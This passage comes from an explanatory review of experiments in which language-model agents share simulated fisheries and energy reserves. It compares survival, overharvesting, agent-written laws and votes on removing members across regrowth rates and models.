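Survival barely changed with language. DeepSeek-V3's groups again lasted 12 months, and GPT-4o-mini's again lasted one month. For GPT-4o, the results table gives 11 months and a figure caption gives 12. Curvo and colleagues conclude that language made no significant difference.

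The catches did change, however. DeepSeek-V3's average fell from 119 tons per agent in English to 86 in Japanese, while GPT-4o's rose from 71 to 87. GPT-4o-mini's agents all took exactly 20 tons in English, but in Japanese their equality score fell from 100% to 54%. Survival also had little room to improve with these models, since two of the three already survived every English run.

### Taking out the trash

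In the rubbish scenario, the house becomes unlivable if the trash reaches 100 units, and taking it out uses an agent's time and resources. Eight of the eleven models survived every run. Five of those eight had collapsed in the fishery: Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B failed every time, and Llama-2-7B reached month 12 in one run of three.

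Curvo and colleagues connect this with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They also noticed that the housemates discussed taking turns, which the fishermen never did. They suggest that the models learned the idea from how people share household chores.

A simpler explanation than loss aversion is that some models may tend to answer with large numbers, which empties the lake in the fishing scenario but keeps the house clean in the trash scenario. GPT-4o-mini's agents each asked for 20 tons of fish in the first month, twice the sustainable share. In one month of a DeepSeek-V3 trash run, the housemates took out between 7 and 14 units each, and the house remained livable. A model with a habit of answering "20" would therefore fail in the fishery and do well in the house, even if its attitude to losses and to the other agents was the same in both. The survival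 results alone aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from loss aversion.

### Mixed groups

To find out whether a good model can rescue a bad one, Curvo and colleagues combined DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini in the fishery.

| Group | Average survival time | Runs that reached month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 months | 3 of 3 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 months | 1 of 3 |
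| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 month | 0 of 3 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 months | 0 of 3 |

The GPT-4o-mini agents overfished in the first month, then cut their catch after the DeepSeek-V3 agents raised the problem in the chat. In one exchange, an agent that had taken 20 tons while the others took 10 agreed to come down to 10 if everyone else did the same. This persuasion could only begin after the first harvest, so groups with more GPT-4o-mini agents had fewer fish left by the time anyone could object.

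GPT-4-turbo was less successful in the same role. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, even though groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents survived every time. The over-usage score was 69%, and one agent in five can account for at most 20%, so the GPT-4-turbo agents must have overfished as well.

A sensible-sounding agreement could have caused this. If four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 20, the 40 tons left grow to 80, from which the group can safely take 40. If everyone then agrees to take 10 tons, the group removes 50. The stock falls to 60 the next month and 20 the month after, and the group empties the lake in month four. A limit of 10 tons each is sustainable only when the lake is full, so a single overshoot makes it too high. Curvo and colleagues observed that the stronger agents sometimes caught less than usual to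 prevent a collapse, as a group in that position has to do.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* reports the broadest recent results with discussion. In its ungoverned groups, 72.5% of 40 fishery runs reached month 12, compared with 20% for the sixteen models of 2024. The eight models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano from OpenAI, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3.

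The two figures are not strictly comparable. The lake has the same capacity and its stock still doubles each month, but each agent now needs 7 tons a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that. This need gives agents a reason to take more, but each dropout leaves fewer agents to feed. In 52.5% of runs, the group reached the end without any agent dropping out. Even so, the rise from 20% is large, and the models behind it include several that their developers sell as small and cheap.

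Newer models may also have an advantage unrelated to their judgment. GovSim's code, prompts and results have been public since 2024, so a model trained later could have learned that the answer is 10 tons each. No one has shown that this happened, but a good score at the standard growth rate doesn't rule it out.

A recent model can still do badly without discussion. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 silent games per scenario with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at a temperature of 0.7. Under a plain prompt to reason and then act, groups lasted an average of 5.6 months in the fishery, 2.6 in the pasture and 1.4 in the pollution scenario. Silent GPT-4o groups lasted longer in all three scenarios in 2024, although the prompts and temperature differed. The fishery was again the easiest scenario, this time with ten times as many runs per scenario.

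*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* studies a different question, how relationships among the agents affect the group. Its agents play the game with discussion and run on other models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

No published run of the standard game appears to use the largest current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with or without discussion. The closest substitutes are mid-sized or older models from the same families, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their recent results with discussion come only from the fishery. In 2024, groups of GPT-4-turbo agents survived every fishery run but no pasture run, so a high survival rate in the fishery is weak evidence about the other two scenarios.

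## What happens when only the regeneration rate is lowered?

The energy-reserve experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues is the only study that lowers the regeneration rate and holds everything else fixed. Groups of all three models tested drained the resource once they needed more than it could regrow. Why they did so is much less clear, because agents that never looked ahead would have produced very similar figures.

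### Four households and a shared reserve

In each run, four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) play households that produce and use electricity. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, of which it can switch off up to 3. Its own battery holds 10 kWh and starts with 2.5. After the first night, a household that stores its whole surplus is still 2.75 kWh short every night, so the four together are short by 11.

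The shared reserve can cover that shortfall. It holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30, the level at which a logistic resource regrows fastest. During the day the reserve regrows, and households can add some of their surplus, losing 5% in transfer. At night each household switches off the flexible demand it has chosen to cut, empties its battery, and requests energy from the reserve. If the requests exceed the available energy, every household receives the same fraction of its request. The grid supplies the rest as expensive "fallback" energy. Heavy use and leaving the reserve below 30% of its capacity both reduce how much it can hold in later rounds.

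An agent cannot request more than its household still needs that night, so unlike an agent in GovSim, it cannot take the whole stock.

Only the regeneration rate r changes between conditions. It falls from 0.917 to 0.611, which raises the demand-to-yield ratio from 0.8 to 1.2. Each model played ten runs of 24 rounds at each of four rates.

### What the agents know

The prompt tells each agent to "maintain your own operational continuity for as long as the run lasts". That means covering the demand it can't switch off, limiting fallback and switch-offs, and keeping useful charge in its battery. The prompt also explains that the reserve is shared and that heavy use lowers its future capacity for everyone, but it contains no instruction to preserve the reserve or to cooperate.

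Each round, the agent sees its own meter readings, the reserve's level and capacity, and that day's expected inflow. It can't send messages, doesn't know how long the run is, and has no record of earlier rounds or of what the others drew. In the first round, the fastest and slowest conditions differ only in the expected inflow, which is 13.75 in the fastest and 9.17 in the slowest. An agent could still work out that there is a problem. It knows from the prompt that all four households have the same role, so it could multiply its own shortfall of 2.75 by four and compare the result, 11, with the inflow.

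However, the prompt's description of the renewable source, "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", is misleading. Under the logistic rule, inflow increases as the reserve drains to half full, then decreases as it drains further. At the slowest rate, a half-full reserve gains 9.2 kWh a day, a quarter-full one gains 6.9, and an empty one gains nothing. An agent that relied on the description would expect a drained reserve to refill fastest, and without a memory of earlier rounds it could not notice the inflow shrinking.

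### How far the reserve fell

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues score each run by its *reserve gap*. For every round, they measure how far the reserve ends the night below its best level, which is half of its current capacity, and express this as a fraction of that level. A night that ends at or above the best level counts as zero. The reserve gap is the average over all T rounds:

gap = (1/T) × Σ max(0, S*(t) − S(t)) / S*(t),

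where S(t) is the closing reserve and S*(t) the best level. If the best level is 30 kWh and the reserve closes at 15, that round contributes 0.5. An empty reserve contributes 1.

As a baseline for judging the scores, the last column of the table gives the reserve gap that agents with no restraint would get. Every night, each household would store its whole surplus, switch nothing off and request whatever it is missing. These values are calculated from the study's equations and are not published results.

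| Demand-to-yield ratio | r | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | No restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.917 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.1 | 0.667 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| 1.2 | 0.611 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 |

The change between 1.0 and 1.1 is very unlikely to be due to chance. For each model, all ten runs at 1.1 had a larger gap than any of the ten at 1.0. Randomly dividing the twenty runs into two groups of ten would produce this result with a probability of 1 in 184,756.

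Agents with no restraint would also have scored zero at 0.8 and 1.0, so the good scores there are not evidence of restraint. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use these conditions as controls, to check that nothing in the prompt makes the agents drain a plentiful reserve. The conditions are sound for that purpose, but they can't show that the agents adapted to the growth rate. With fixed needs and a cap on requests, a group that behaved the same way at all four rates would also produce the sharp change at 1.0.

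Grok's agents seem to have shown no restraint. Their score is almost identical to that of the no-restraint rule at every ratio, and at 1.1 their ten runs differed by only about 0.001. GPT's agents did hold back, but their gap was 37% of the no-restraint figure at 1.1 and 68% at 1.2, so their restraint achieved less when they needed it more.

### Requests, timing and the bill

At a ratio of 1.2, total requests in the first twelve rounds averaged 1.04 times the peak regrowth for GPT, 1.11 times for Grok and 1.48 times for Gemini. The no-restraint rule again gives the same figure as Grok.

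Gemini's figure looks the worst, but it probably overstates how much its agents drained the reserve. Households that store their whole surplus can request at most 11 kWh a round between them, or 1.2 times the peak. Gemini's agents must therefore have kept some of their surplus out of their batteries, probably by sending it to the reserve and drawing it back at night. Doing this raises the request figure without draining the reserve by the same amount. It would also explain why their reserve lost 2.7 kWh of capacity at a ratio of 1.0, while the other two models' reserves lost about 1.5 kWh.

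The reserve drained gradually. At a regeneration rate of 1.1, the average reserve first fell below its best level between rounds 8 and 12, depending on the model, and at 1.2 between rounds 5 and 7. After that, each decline led to further decline. Of the 30 runs at 1.2, 29 ended with a practically empty reserve. On average, this happened in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT.

The agents themselves were worse off as a result. Average fallback energy over a run rose from 1.3 kWh at a ratio of 1.0 to 16.8 at 1.2 for GPT, from 6.5 to 39.7 for Gemini and from 0.5 to 28.4 for Grok. At 1.2, at least 93% of it came in the second half of the run. An empty reserve can't recover by itself. The households would have had to refill it from their own surplus, and they didn't restore it in any run.

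Fallback understates the loss because it counts only the energy households buy, not the energy they do without. With an empty reserve, the four households are 11 kWh short every round. Grok's reserve was empty for about the last ten rounds, a shortfall of roughly 110 kWh, but its agents bought only 28 kWh. They must have covered most of the rest by using less. These agents could therefore cut their demand, but they mainly did so after the reserve had run out.

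Households would have given up much less electricity by cutting their use earlier. At a ratio of 1.2, each household needed to switch off only about half a kilowatt-hour a night to hold the reserve near its best level. Over 24 rounds, that adds up to less than 50 kWh for the whole group, compared with the roughly 110 kWh that an unrestrained group goes without.

### Faster regrowth and more thinking

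Slow regrowth and scarcity occur together in the main experiment, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested them separately. They raised r to 0.90, almost the fastest rate, and raised the group's need from 11 to 16.2 kWh to keep the ratio at 1.2. The reserve gap was 0.630 for GPT and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok, worse than in the slow version. Depletion therefore doesn't require slow recovery, but the result doesn't show that fast regrowth makes things worse, because the group now overshoots the peak by 2.7 kWh a round instead of 1.8, while the reserve is the same size. The no-restraint rule gives 0.716 here if the batteries start with the same charge as before.

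In the second check, the models reasoned for longer before answering, at the original ratio of 1.2. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but neither increase is statistically significant. Even with more reasoning, the average reserve of all three models dropped below its best level at some point.

Gemini's improvement is the study's most informative result about the causes of depletion, because only the amount of reasoning changed while the model, prompt and goal stayed the same. At least for this model, most of the depletion seems to have come from failing to think the problem through rather than from a settled preference for energy now. Grok's result doesn't suggest the same cause, since its agents scored 0.581 with more reasoning, almost the same as the 0.582 that the no-restraint rule gives.

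### Two computed benchmarks

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks to check whether the groups could have done better and whether selfish agents would have done better. In both, a household loses one point for every kWh of fallback and half a point for every kWh it switches off, and later rounds are weighted by a discount factor. Keeping the reserve full earns no points in itself.

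The *social planner* picks one policy for all four households to maximize the group's total. In *open access*, each household maximizes only its own total, and the computation searches for a set of policies where no household can gain much by changing only its own. In both cases, a policy is three fixed fractions: the fraction of surplus to contribute, the fraction of flexible demand to switch off, and the fraction of the remaining need to request.

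In every condition, a planner with a discount factor of 0.95 keeps the reserve at or above its best level, so the depletion was avoidable. Selfish households with the same discount factor also preserve the reserve, so self-interest alone does not explain the depletion. They deplete it only when they discount the future more heavily, as the table of open-access reserve gaps shows.

| Discount factor | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.2, fast regrowth |
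|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 | 0.045 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 | 0.003 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.000 |
| 0.94 and above | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the first two columns, GPT's gaps fall between the values for discount factors of 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's fall between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's are close to those for 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave "like impatient optimisers". Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces the weight of round 14, when an unrestrained group runs out of energy, from about half that of round 1 to about a quarter.

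### What "impatient" says about motive

The phrase describes how the reserve changes over time. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that they are not estimating a discount factor inside the models. Limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows, or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern, and their experiment can't distinguish between them.

Impatience seems to be a poor explanation of the agents' behavior, even as a description. If GPT's agents had a discount factor between 0.91 and 0.92, their gap under fast regrowth should have been at most 0.045, but it was 0.630. No discount factor in the table predicts a gap close to that. The models' position near 0.90 in the main experiment is also weaker evidence of impatience than it appears, because at 0.90 the selfish optimum under scarcity has the same reserve gap as the no-restraint rule. Grok's agents could have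 matched the benchmark because they considered the future but gave it little weight, or because they filled in their unmet need every night without considering the future. The fast-regrowth runs favor the second explanation, since the no-restraint rule predicts Grok's result there (0.716 against 0.717) and the benchmark does not.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) builds this distinction into a statistical model of choices in three games, including a common-pool resource game. The model estimates what an agent values, such as its own payoff, the payoffs of others, equality and the environment, separately from how it decides. The decision parameters include a discount factor and the probability that the agent looks only one step ahead. An agent with a discount factor of zero makes the same choices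 as one that always plans a single step, but the first places no value on future payoffs, while the second doesn't plan far enough to consider them. Abels and colleagues found that estimating values and decision habits together predicted unseen choices better than assuming perfect planning, which means treating every planning error as a preference.

The energy study is a weak test of greed for other reasons too. The agents were told to look after their own supply, and they could not take more than they needed. Each agent also never learned what the others had drawn, so it could not tell whether they were matching its restraint.

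The findings also come from only three models and one prompt. Two of the models are small, cheap versions, and Gemini's response to longer reasoning suggests that more capable models might do better. The benchmarks are limited too, because each policy is a set of fixed fractions, so a household can't cut back when the reserve runs low or punish others for overuse. Depletion was still avoidable, since a more flexible planner could only do better. But selfish households with more flexible strategies might preserve or deplete the reserve at other discount factors, so the figures of 0.90 and 0.95 hold only for this simplified game.

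### Other comparisons of growth rates

No published study appears to have lowered GovSim's regeneration factor step by step with language-model agents, although this would only require changing one number in the program and the prompt. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* keeps the monthly doubling and shrinks the lake's capacity instead.

The closest study, *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), compares two growth rates. Groups of seven models harvest a logistic fish stock at r = 0.2, labelled harsh, or r = 0.6, labelled rich. The harsh setting supports only a third of the harvest that the rich one does. The agents eat a fixed amount each round and can starve. They can give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, and they vote on a shared rule. They aren't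 told how the stock grows, so they have to infer it from what happens. Each condition has ten runs of at most 50 rounds.

In the harsh setting, where the stock grew slowly, groups of the smaller models collapsed early whether their initial instructions were altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish. With the larger models, altruistic groups lasted longer. In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 groups often came close to round 50, while those of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to end around round 30. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time in the rich setting, but only 6% in the harsh one.

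Groups in this simulation can fail by fishing too little as well as by overfishing, because a run also ends when the first agent starves. In the rich setting, some altruistic groups of smaller models died out because they fished too little. A short survival time in Gupta and colleagues' results can therefore mean too much restraint, which would count as a success in GovSim. They also ran a finer sweep, with 100 runs for each combination of growth rate and punishment strength, but used agents that follow simple programmed rules. Stronger punishment generally helped those agents when r was between 0.25 and 0.75. It is unknown whether language models would follow the same pattern.

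Lowering the regeneration rate is useful only if a group can sustain the resource at the normal rate, and some language-model groups can't. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compares people with language models in a game of harvesting apples that grow back. The researchers tested only people when they lowered the regrowth rate and made the game four times longer, because the language-model groups had already harvested all the apples within the original 250 steps. The people mostly sustained the apples at the lower rate.

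### When the growth rate is random

Real fisheries have good and bad years. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) modified GovSim to draw the regeneration factor g at random each month, with every value between 1 and 3 equally likely. The fish don't reproduce when g is 1, and they triple when it is 3. The agents know the range, but they have to fish before the month's number is drawn.

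The average factor is 2, as in the standard game, so it is tempting to conclude that the group can still take half the fish. It can't, quite. If the group takes half, the stock is multiplied by g/2 each month. The average of g/2 is 1, but over many months growth compounds, so what counts is the average of its logarithm:

½ ∫₁³ ln g dg − ln 2 = 0.648 − 0.693 = −0.045.

Since e^−0.045 is about 0.956, a stock with no upper limit would typically shrink by about 4% a month, or by nearly a quarter over six months. This is because uneven growth compounds to less than steady growth with the same average. For example, a month at 1.5 and a month at 2.5 together multiply the fish by 3.75, while two months at 2 multiply them by 4. To hold such a stock steady, the group would have to take slightly less than 48%.

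The limit of 100 tons makes matters worse because any growth beyond it is lost. If the group takes 50 tons from a full lake, a factor above 2 only refills it, while a factor below 2 leaves it short. The expected stock a month later is therefore 87.5 tons, and a group that keeps taking 50 can soon deplete the lake. For example, after a factor of 1.2, the lake holds 60 tons. Another catch of 50 leaves 10, which can grow to 30 at most.

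Faulkner and colleagues define the safe catch differently from GovSim. Their threshold is the largest catch that still lets the lake refill completely. With k agents, a stock S and a capacity M, each agent can take (Sg − M)/(kg). For eight agents at a full lake with g = 2, this gives 6.25 tons each, the same as half the stock divided by eight. If the lake has fallen to 60 tons, GovSim's threshold allows the group 30 tons and theirs allows 10. Theirs is the better guide for a lake that needs to recover, but both formulas require g, which the agents don't have when they fish.

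Their main question was whether leaders help. In some groups, four agents are candidates for leader, and each one's prompt describes how much it cares about others, ranging from altruistic through prosocial and individualistic to competitive. The candidates publish plans, and the other agents elect one of them every month. Other groups have one permanent leader, or none. Each run lasts six months and has eight or twenty agents, with ten runs per condition. The table shows average survival time and total catch for runs where the prompt asked the agents to be honest.

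| Model and group size | No leader | Elected leader | Permanent prosocial leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | 1.9 months, 118 tons | 4.5 months, 179 tons | 5.8 months, 221 tons |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents | 3.5 months, 153 tons | 5.4 months, 178 tons | 6.0 months, 173 tons |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | 1.0 month, 100 tons | 5.6 months, 161 tons | 6.0 months, 173 tons |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents | 5.9 months, 114 tons | 5.7 months, 213 tons | 6.0 months, 224 tons |

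Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leaders raised the total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with no leader. Averaging their tables, which cover all 640 runs, gives smaller gains of about 43% and 58%. The benefit is still substantial, but it differs between models. Leaderless groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Leaderless Gemini groups nearly always survived but caught very little, and leaders mainly got them to fish more.

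The elections themselves may not have caused the gain. A permanent prosocial leader matched or beat elected leaders on survival in all four rows of the table, and on catch in three of them. Groups with a permanent competitive leader did very badly. With Gemini, they collapsed in the first month of every run, although leaderless groups usually lasted the full six. The competitive leader alone asked for about 60 tons a month. Agents tended to vote for the altruistic and prosocial candidates, so an election mostly protects the group from a competitive leader. Part of the gain could also come from the prompts, since groups with elections contain several agents told to care about others and leaderless groups contain none.

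The study provides little evidence about the effect of randomness, because g was random in all of its runs. GPT-4o groups survived every fishery run in Piatti and colleagues' standard game, but without a leader they survived none here. Unpredictable growth could be the reason, but the groups also had eight members instead of five, which lowers the equal share of a full lake from 10 tons to 6.25. An agent that kept taking 10 tons would therefore have been well over its share. Faulkner and colleagues did not run leaderless groups of eight with g fixed at 2, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

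## What happens when there is too little for everyone?

Restraint solves some shortages but not others. In the energy reserve, four households needed more than the reserve could regrow, but they could still have preserved it by switching off a little demand each night, so collapse there is a failure of the group. If every user has a fixed need, and those needs add up to more than the resource can supply, someone goes short however carefully the group harvests. Losing a member then proves very little about the agents, though losing the whole resource may still be informative.

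*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* uses three fisheries designed to create both situations. They differ only in how much fish the lake can hold.

### Three lakes and a fixed need

As in the runs described earlier, five agents share a lake whose stock doubles each round, and an agent drops out if its catch and savings can't cover the 7 tons it needs. The group therefore needs 35 tons a round, for up to 12 rounds. All three lakes start full at 100 tons. The first keeps that capacity, while the capacity of the other two falls by up to 15 tons a round, to 65 tons in one and 56 in the other.

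| | Capacity stays at 100 | Capacity falls to 65 | Capacity falls to 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable yield at the final capacity | 50 | 32.5 | 28 |
| Group's need | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Demand-to-yield ratio | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.25 |

Agents at the first lake need ordinary restraint. Once the second lake has shrunk, its regrowth can't feed five agents unless they have saved enough beforehand. Half of the second lake's capacity, summed over 12 rounds, is 50 + 42.5 + 35 + 9 × 32.5 = 420 tons, which is exactly what five agents need. The same sum for the third lake is 379.5 tons, which is 40.5 too few.

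These sums slightly understate what the lakes can supply. When capacity is about to fall, the group only has to leave enough fish to fill the smaller lake, so it can take more than half of the current stock. In the second lake, it can catch 57.5, 50 and 37.5 tons in the first three rounds and save 40 tons after feeding everyone. After that, the catch falls short by 2.5 tons a round, or 22.5 tons in total, so 17.5 tons of the saved fish are left over.

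In the third lake, the best plan saves 44.5 tons in the first three rounds, but the shortfall is then 7 tons a round for nine rounds. Even if the group also runs down the lake at the end, when there are no later rounds to save for, it comes up 11 tons short in round 12. Under the published rules, then, perfect planners could feed all five agents for only eleven of the twelve rounds.

The results suggest that the program was slightly more lenient than its published rules. On the first lake, GPT-5.4 Mini's agents took exactly 7 tons each in every round. Under those rules, the same catch on the third lake would have emptied it in round 6, after 189 tons. Instead, their groups lasted seven rounds in every run and caught about 227 tons. If the program applied each cut in capacity one round late, taking 7 tons each would have lasted seven rounds and yielded 224 tons. The same assumption fits this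 model's results on the second lake.

With that extra round of plenty, five agents could survive on the third lake. They could save up to 59.5 tons by the end of round four, and would need about 40 tons of that afterward if they also ran down the lake in the last rounds. So the condition the study labels "fatal" may have been survivable, but only for a group that foresaw the decline and saved about two-thirds of what it could.

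### Eight models on the three lakes

Each of the eight models played five runs per lake under each set of rules, so every percentage in the table comes from 40 runs. "No starvation" means the group reached round 12 without any agent dropping out for lack of fish. "Overshoot" is the share of rounds in which the group's catch exceeded half of the lake's capacity.

| | Capacity stays at 100 | Falls to 65 | Falls to 56 |
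|---|---|---|---|
| **Without laws** | | | |
| No starvation | 52.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Reached round 12 with at least one agent | 72.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Overshoot | 20.8% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| **With agent-written laws** | | | |
| No starvation | 75.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Reached round 12 with at least one agent | 85.0% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Overshoot | 19.8% | 53.1% | 57.7% |

The sharpest drop is between the first lake and the second. All five agents could have survived on the second lake, but only two of the 40 groups without laws kept everyone alive, both made up of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents. These failures are therefore evidence about the agents, unlike failures on the third lake. But they don't show exactly why the agents failed, because success required anticipating the decline and saving for it as well as limiting their catch.

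The first lake could have fed everyone, but groups still failed there in opposite ways. Claude Haiku 4.5's agents overshot in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3's agents never overshot, and all five of its groups reached round 12, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were still in the game. The others had starved because they caught too little.

### Need looks like overfishing

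The zero on the third lake is almost no evidence about the agents' greed or arithmetic, because even agents that understood the lake perfectly and cared only about each other would have lost a member under the published rules. If the program was more lenient than those rules, such agents could have avoided the loss only by foreseeing the decline and saving for it.

Much of the increase in overshoot comes from how the study measures it, although overshoot seems more informative because a group chooses its catch. Five agents who each take what they need catch 35 tons, which is within the limit of 50 on the first lake but above the limits of 32.5 and 28 on the other two. GPT-5.4 Mini's overshoot therefore rose from 0% on the first lake to 50% and 42.9% on the others, with little sign that its agents had become greedier. The measure also counts good planning as overshoot while the lake is shrinking.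 The best plan for the second lake takes more than half of capacity in each of the first three rounds, so a group that followed it would have 25% overshoot.

A better benchmark is how long a group lasts if everyone takes 7 tons. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups lasted eight rounds on the second lake and seven on the third. Haiku's lasted 2.8 rounds on the second lake and caught about 49 tons a round, well above their need. Haiku's agents overfished just as badly on the first lake, where there was no coming decline that might justify catching extra early to build up savings. Something other than scarcity must therefore explain their overfishing, and it could be either greed or bad arithmetic.

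Total collapse on the third lake was avoidable too. Four agents need 28 tons a round, exactly what the shrunken lake regrows, so a group that lost one member in time could have continued indefinitely. Yet 80% of the groups without laws had no one left by round 12. A group can collapse even if no agent takes more than the 7 tons it needs to survive, because none of them goes without. If five agents each take that amount every round from a lake of 56 tons, the stock falls to 42, then to 14, and then there isn't enough for anyone.

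### Laws, reasoning and a reserve

In the governed runs, agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, that changed catch limits, penalties, savings or membership. The simulation tested each proposal on a copy of the game before the agents voted, then enforced any law that won a majority.

On the first lake, laws raised the share of groups without starvation from 52.5% to 75%. That difference is significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after a correction for the six comparisons the study made (p = 0.211). Much of the increase came from Haiku, with four of its five groups avoiding starvation under laws, compared with none without them. On the two shrinking lakes, laws made no significant difference to survival.

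The study then changed the governed version of the third lake in three separate ways.

| Change | No starvation | Overshoot | Laws passed, as a share of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 57.7% | 23.6% |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 35.0% | 62.0% |
| Treasury of 100 tons at the start | 27.5% | 57.3% | 24.4% |
| One agent enacts laws without a vote | 15.0% | 48.6% | 100% |

Extended reasoning and the treasury each produced eleven successes in 40 runs, but in different ways. All eleven groups that succeeded with extended reasoning survived by removing members. Fewer agents need fewer fish, so the fall in overshoot doesn't show that the remaining agents got better at calculating the yield. Reasoning didn't help every model. Qwen 3.5 Flash groups lasted 2.8 rounds with it and 10.4 without, even though they rarely overshot.

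Eleven groups succeeded with the treasury, and ten of them kept all five members. The treasury held far more fish than the shortfall, but agents could receive them only if the group passed a law to distribute them. Qwen 3.5 Flash groups succeeded in all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 groups in three each, and groups of the other five models in none. Overshoot barely changed, so the treasury made up for the shortage without making the agents fish more carefully.

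Removing the vote helped less, and the improvement to 15% was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). The single lawmaker passed every removal it proposed but enacted fewer laws per run than majority rule did, so the two conditions differ in the amount of lawmaking as well as in who decides.

### Why agents voted against removals

Agents on the third lake often proposed removing some of the group, which would have matched need to supply. In the ordinary governed runs, they wrote 118 laws whose test results named at least one agent for removal, and two of these laws passed.

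Self-protection explains part of this. When a proposal would have removed two or more agents, those due to leave voted yes 6% of the time. But those due to stay voted yes only 18% of the time, so most voters also refused to remove others. Many proposals were also harsher than the yield required. Of the 118, 91 would have removed at least two agents, although removing one was enough if the lake was still full. Once a group had depleted its lake, removing one might not have been enough.

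A separate test varied when one removal law, taken from a run, would take effect. Voters approved it 8.3% of the time when the ballot named the agent who would leave immediately, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen only if the stock later fell below a certain level. Misreading doesn't seem to explain the difference, because two-thirds of the voters on the conditional version mentioned the removal in their own words.

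In another test, the agents saw the arithmetic before voting. They read that the lake would hold 56 tons throughout, that five agents would need 420 tons over the run, that the lake could supply at most 364, and that four agents could survive. When asked to approve their own removal, they agreed 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The numbers were the same each time, so a "no" vote in this test is weak evidence of poor arithmetic. It is also not evidence of the kind of greed that leads to overfishing, since an agent that refuses to starve may still take no more than it needs.

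The voters in this test had more help than the lawmakers in the live runs. Every lawmaker was given rules that listed the lake's capacity as 100 tons, even on the shrinking lakes, although the agents could also see the current state of the game. Some noticed the decline. A comment in one of the two removal laws that passed lists the capacity as 56 tons, and that law removed four of the five agents, including its author.

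### More users, same lake

Adding users can create scarcity without any change to the resource. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, placed between 4 and 20 agents on a lake with a capacity of 3,000 fish. The lake starts full, and each agent can catch up to 100 fish a round. If P is the stock left after the harvest, the next round begins with

P + 0.3 × P × (1 − P/3,000),

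up to capacity. Regrowth peaks when the harvest leaves 1,500 fish, which produce 0.3 × 1,500 × 0.5 = 225 more. The group can therefore take 225 fish every round from a stock of 1,725.

A full lake behaves differently here from one in GovSim. Any catch from 3,000 fish leaves the next round's stock smaller, because logistic growth is slowest near capacity. The sustainability threshold therefore starts at zero, and a group that stayed within it would never catch anything. Sensible agents let the stock fall to about 1,725 fish and then hold it there.

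The last column below, calculated from these rules, shows how soon the lake would collapse if every agent always took the maximum. A run has 15 rounds, and the first is for discussion only.

| Agents | Equal share of the peak regrowth | Collapse if everyone takes 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.3 | 13th harvest |
| 8 | 28.1 | 5th harvest |
| 12 | 18.8 | 3rd harvest |
| 16 | 14.1 | 2nd harvest |
| 20 | 11.3 | 2nd harvest |

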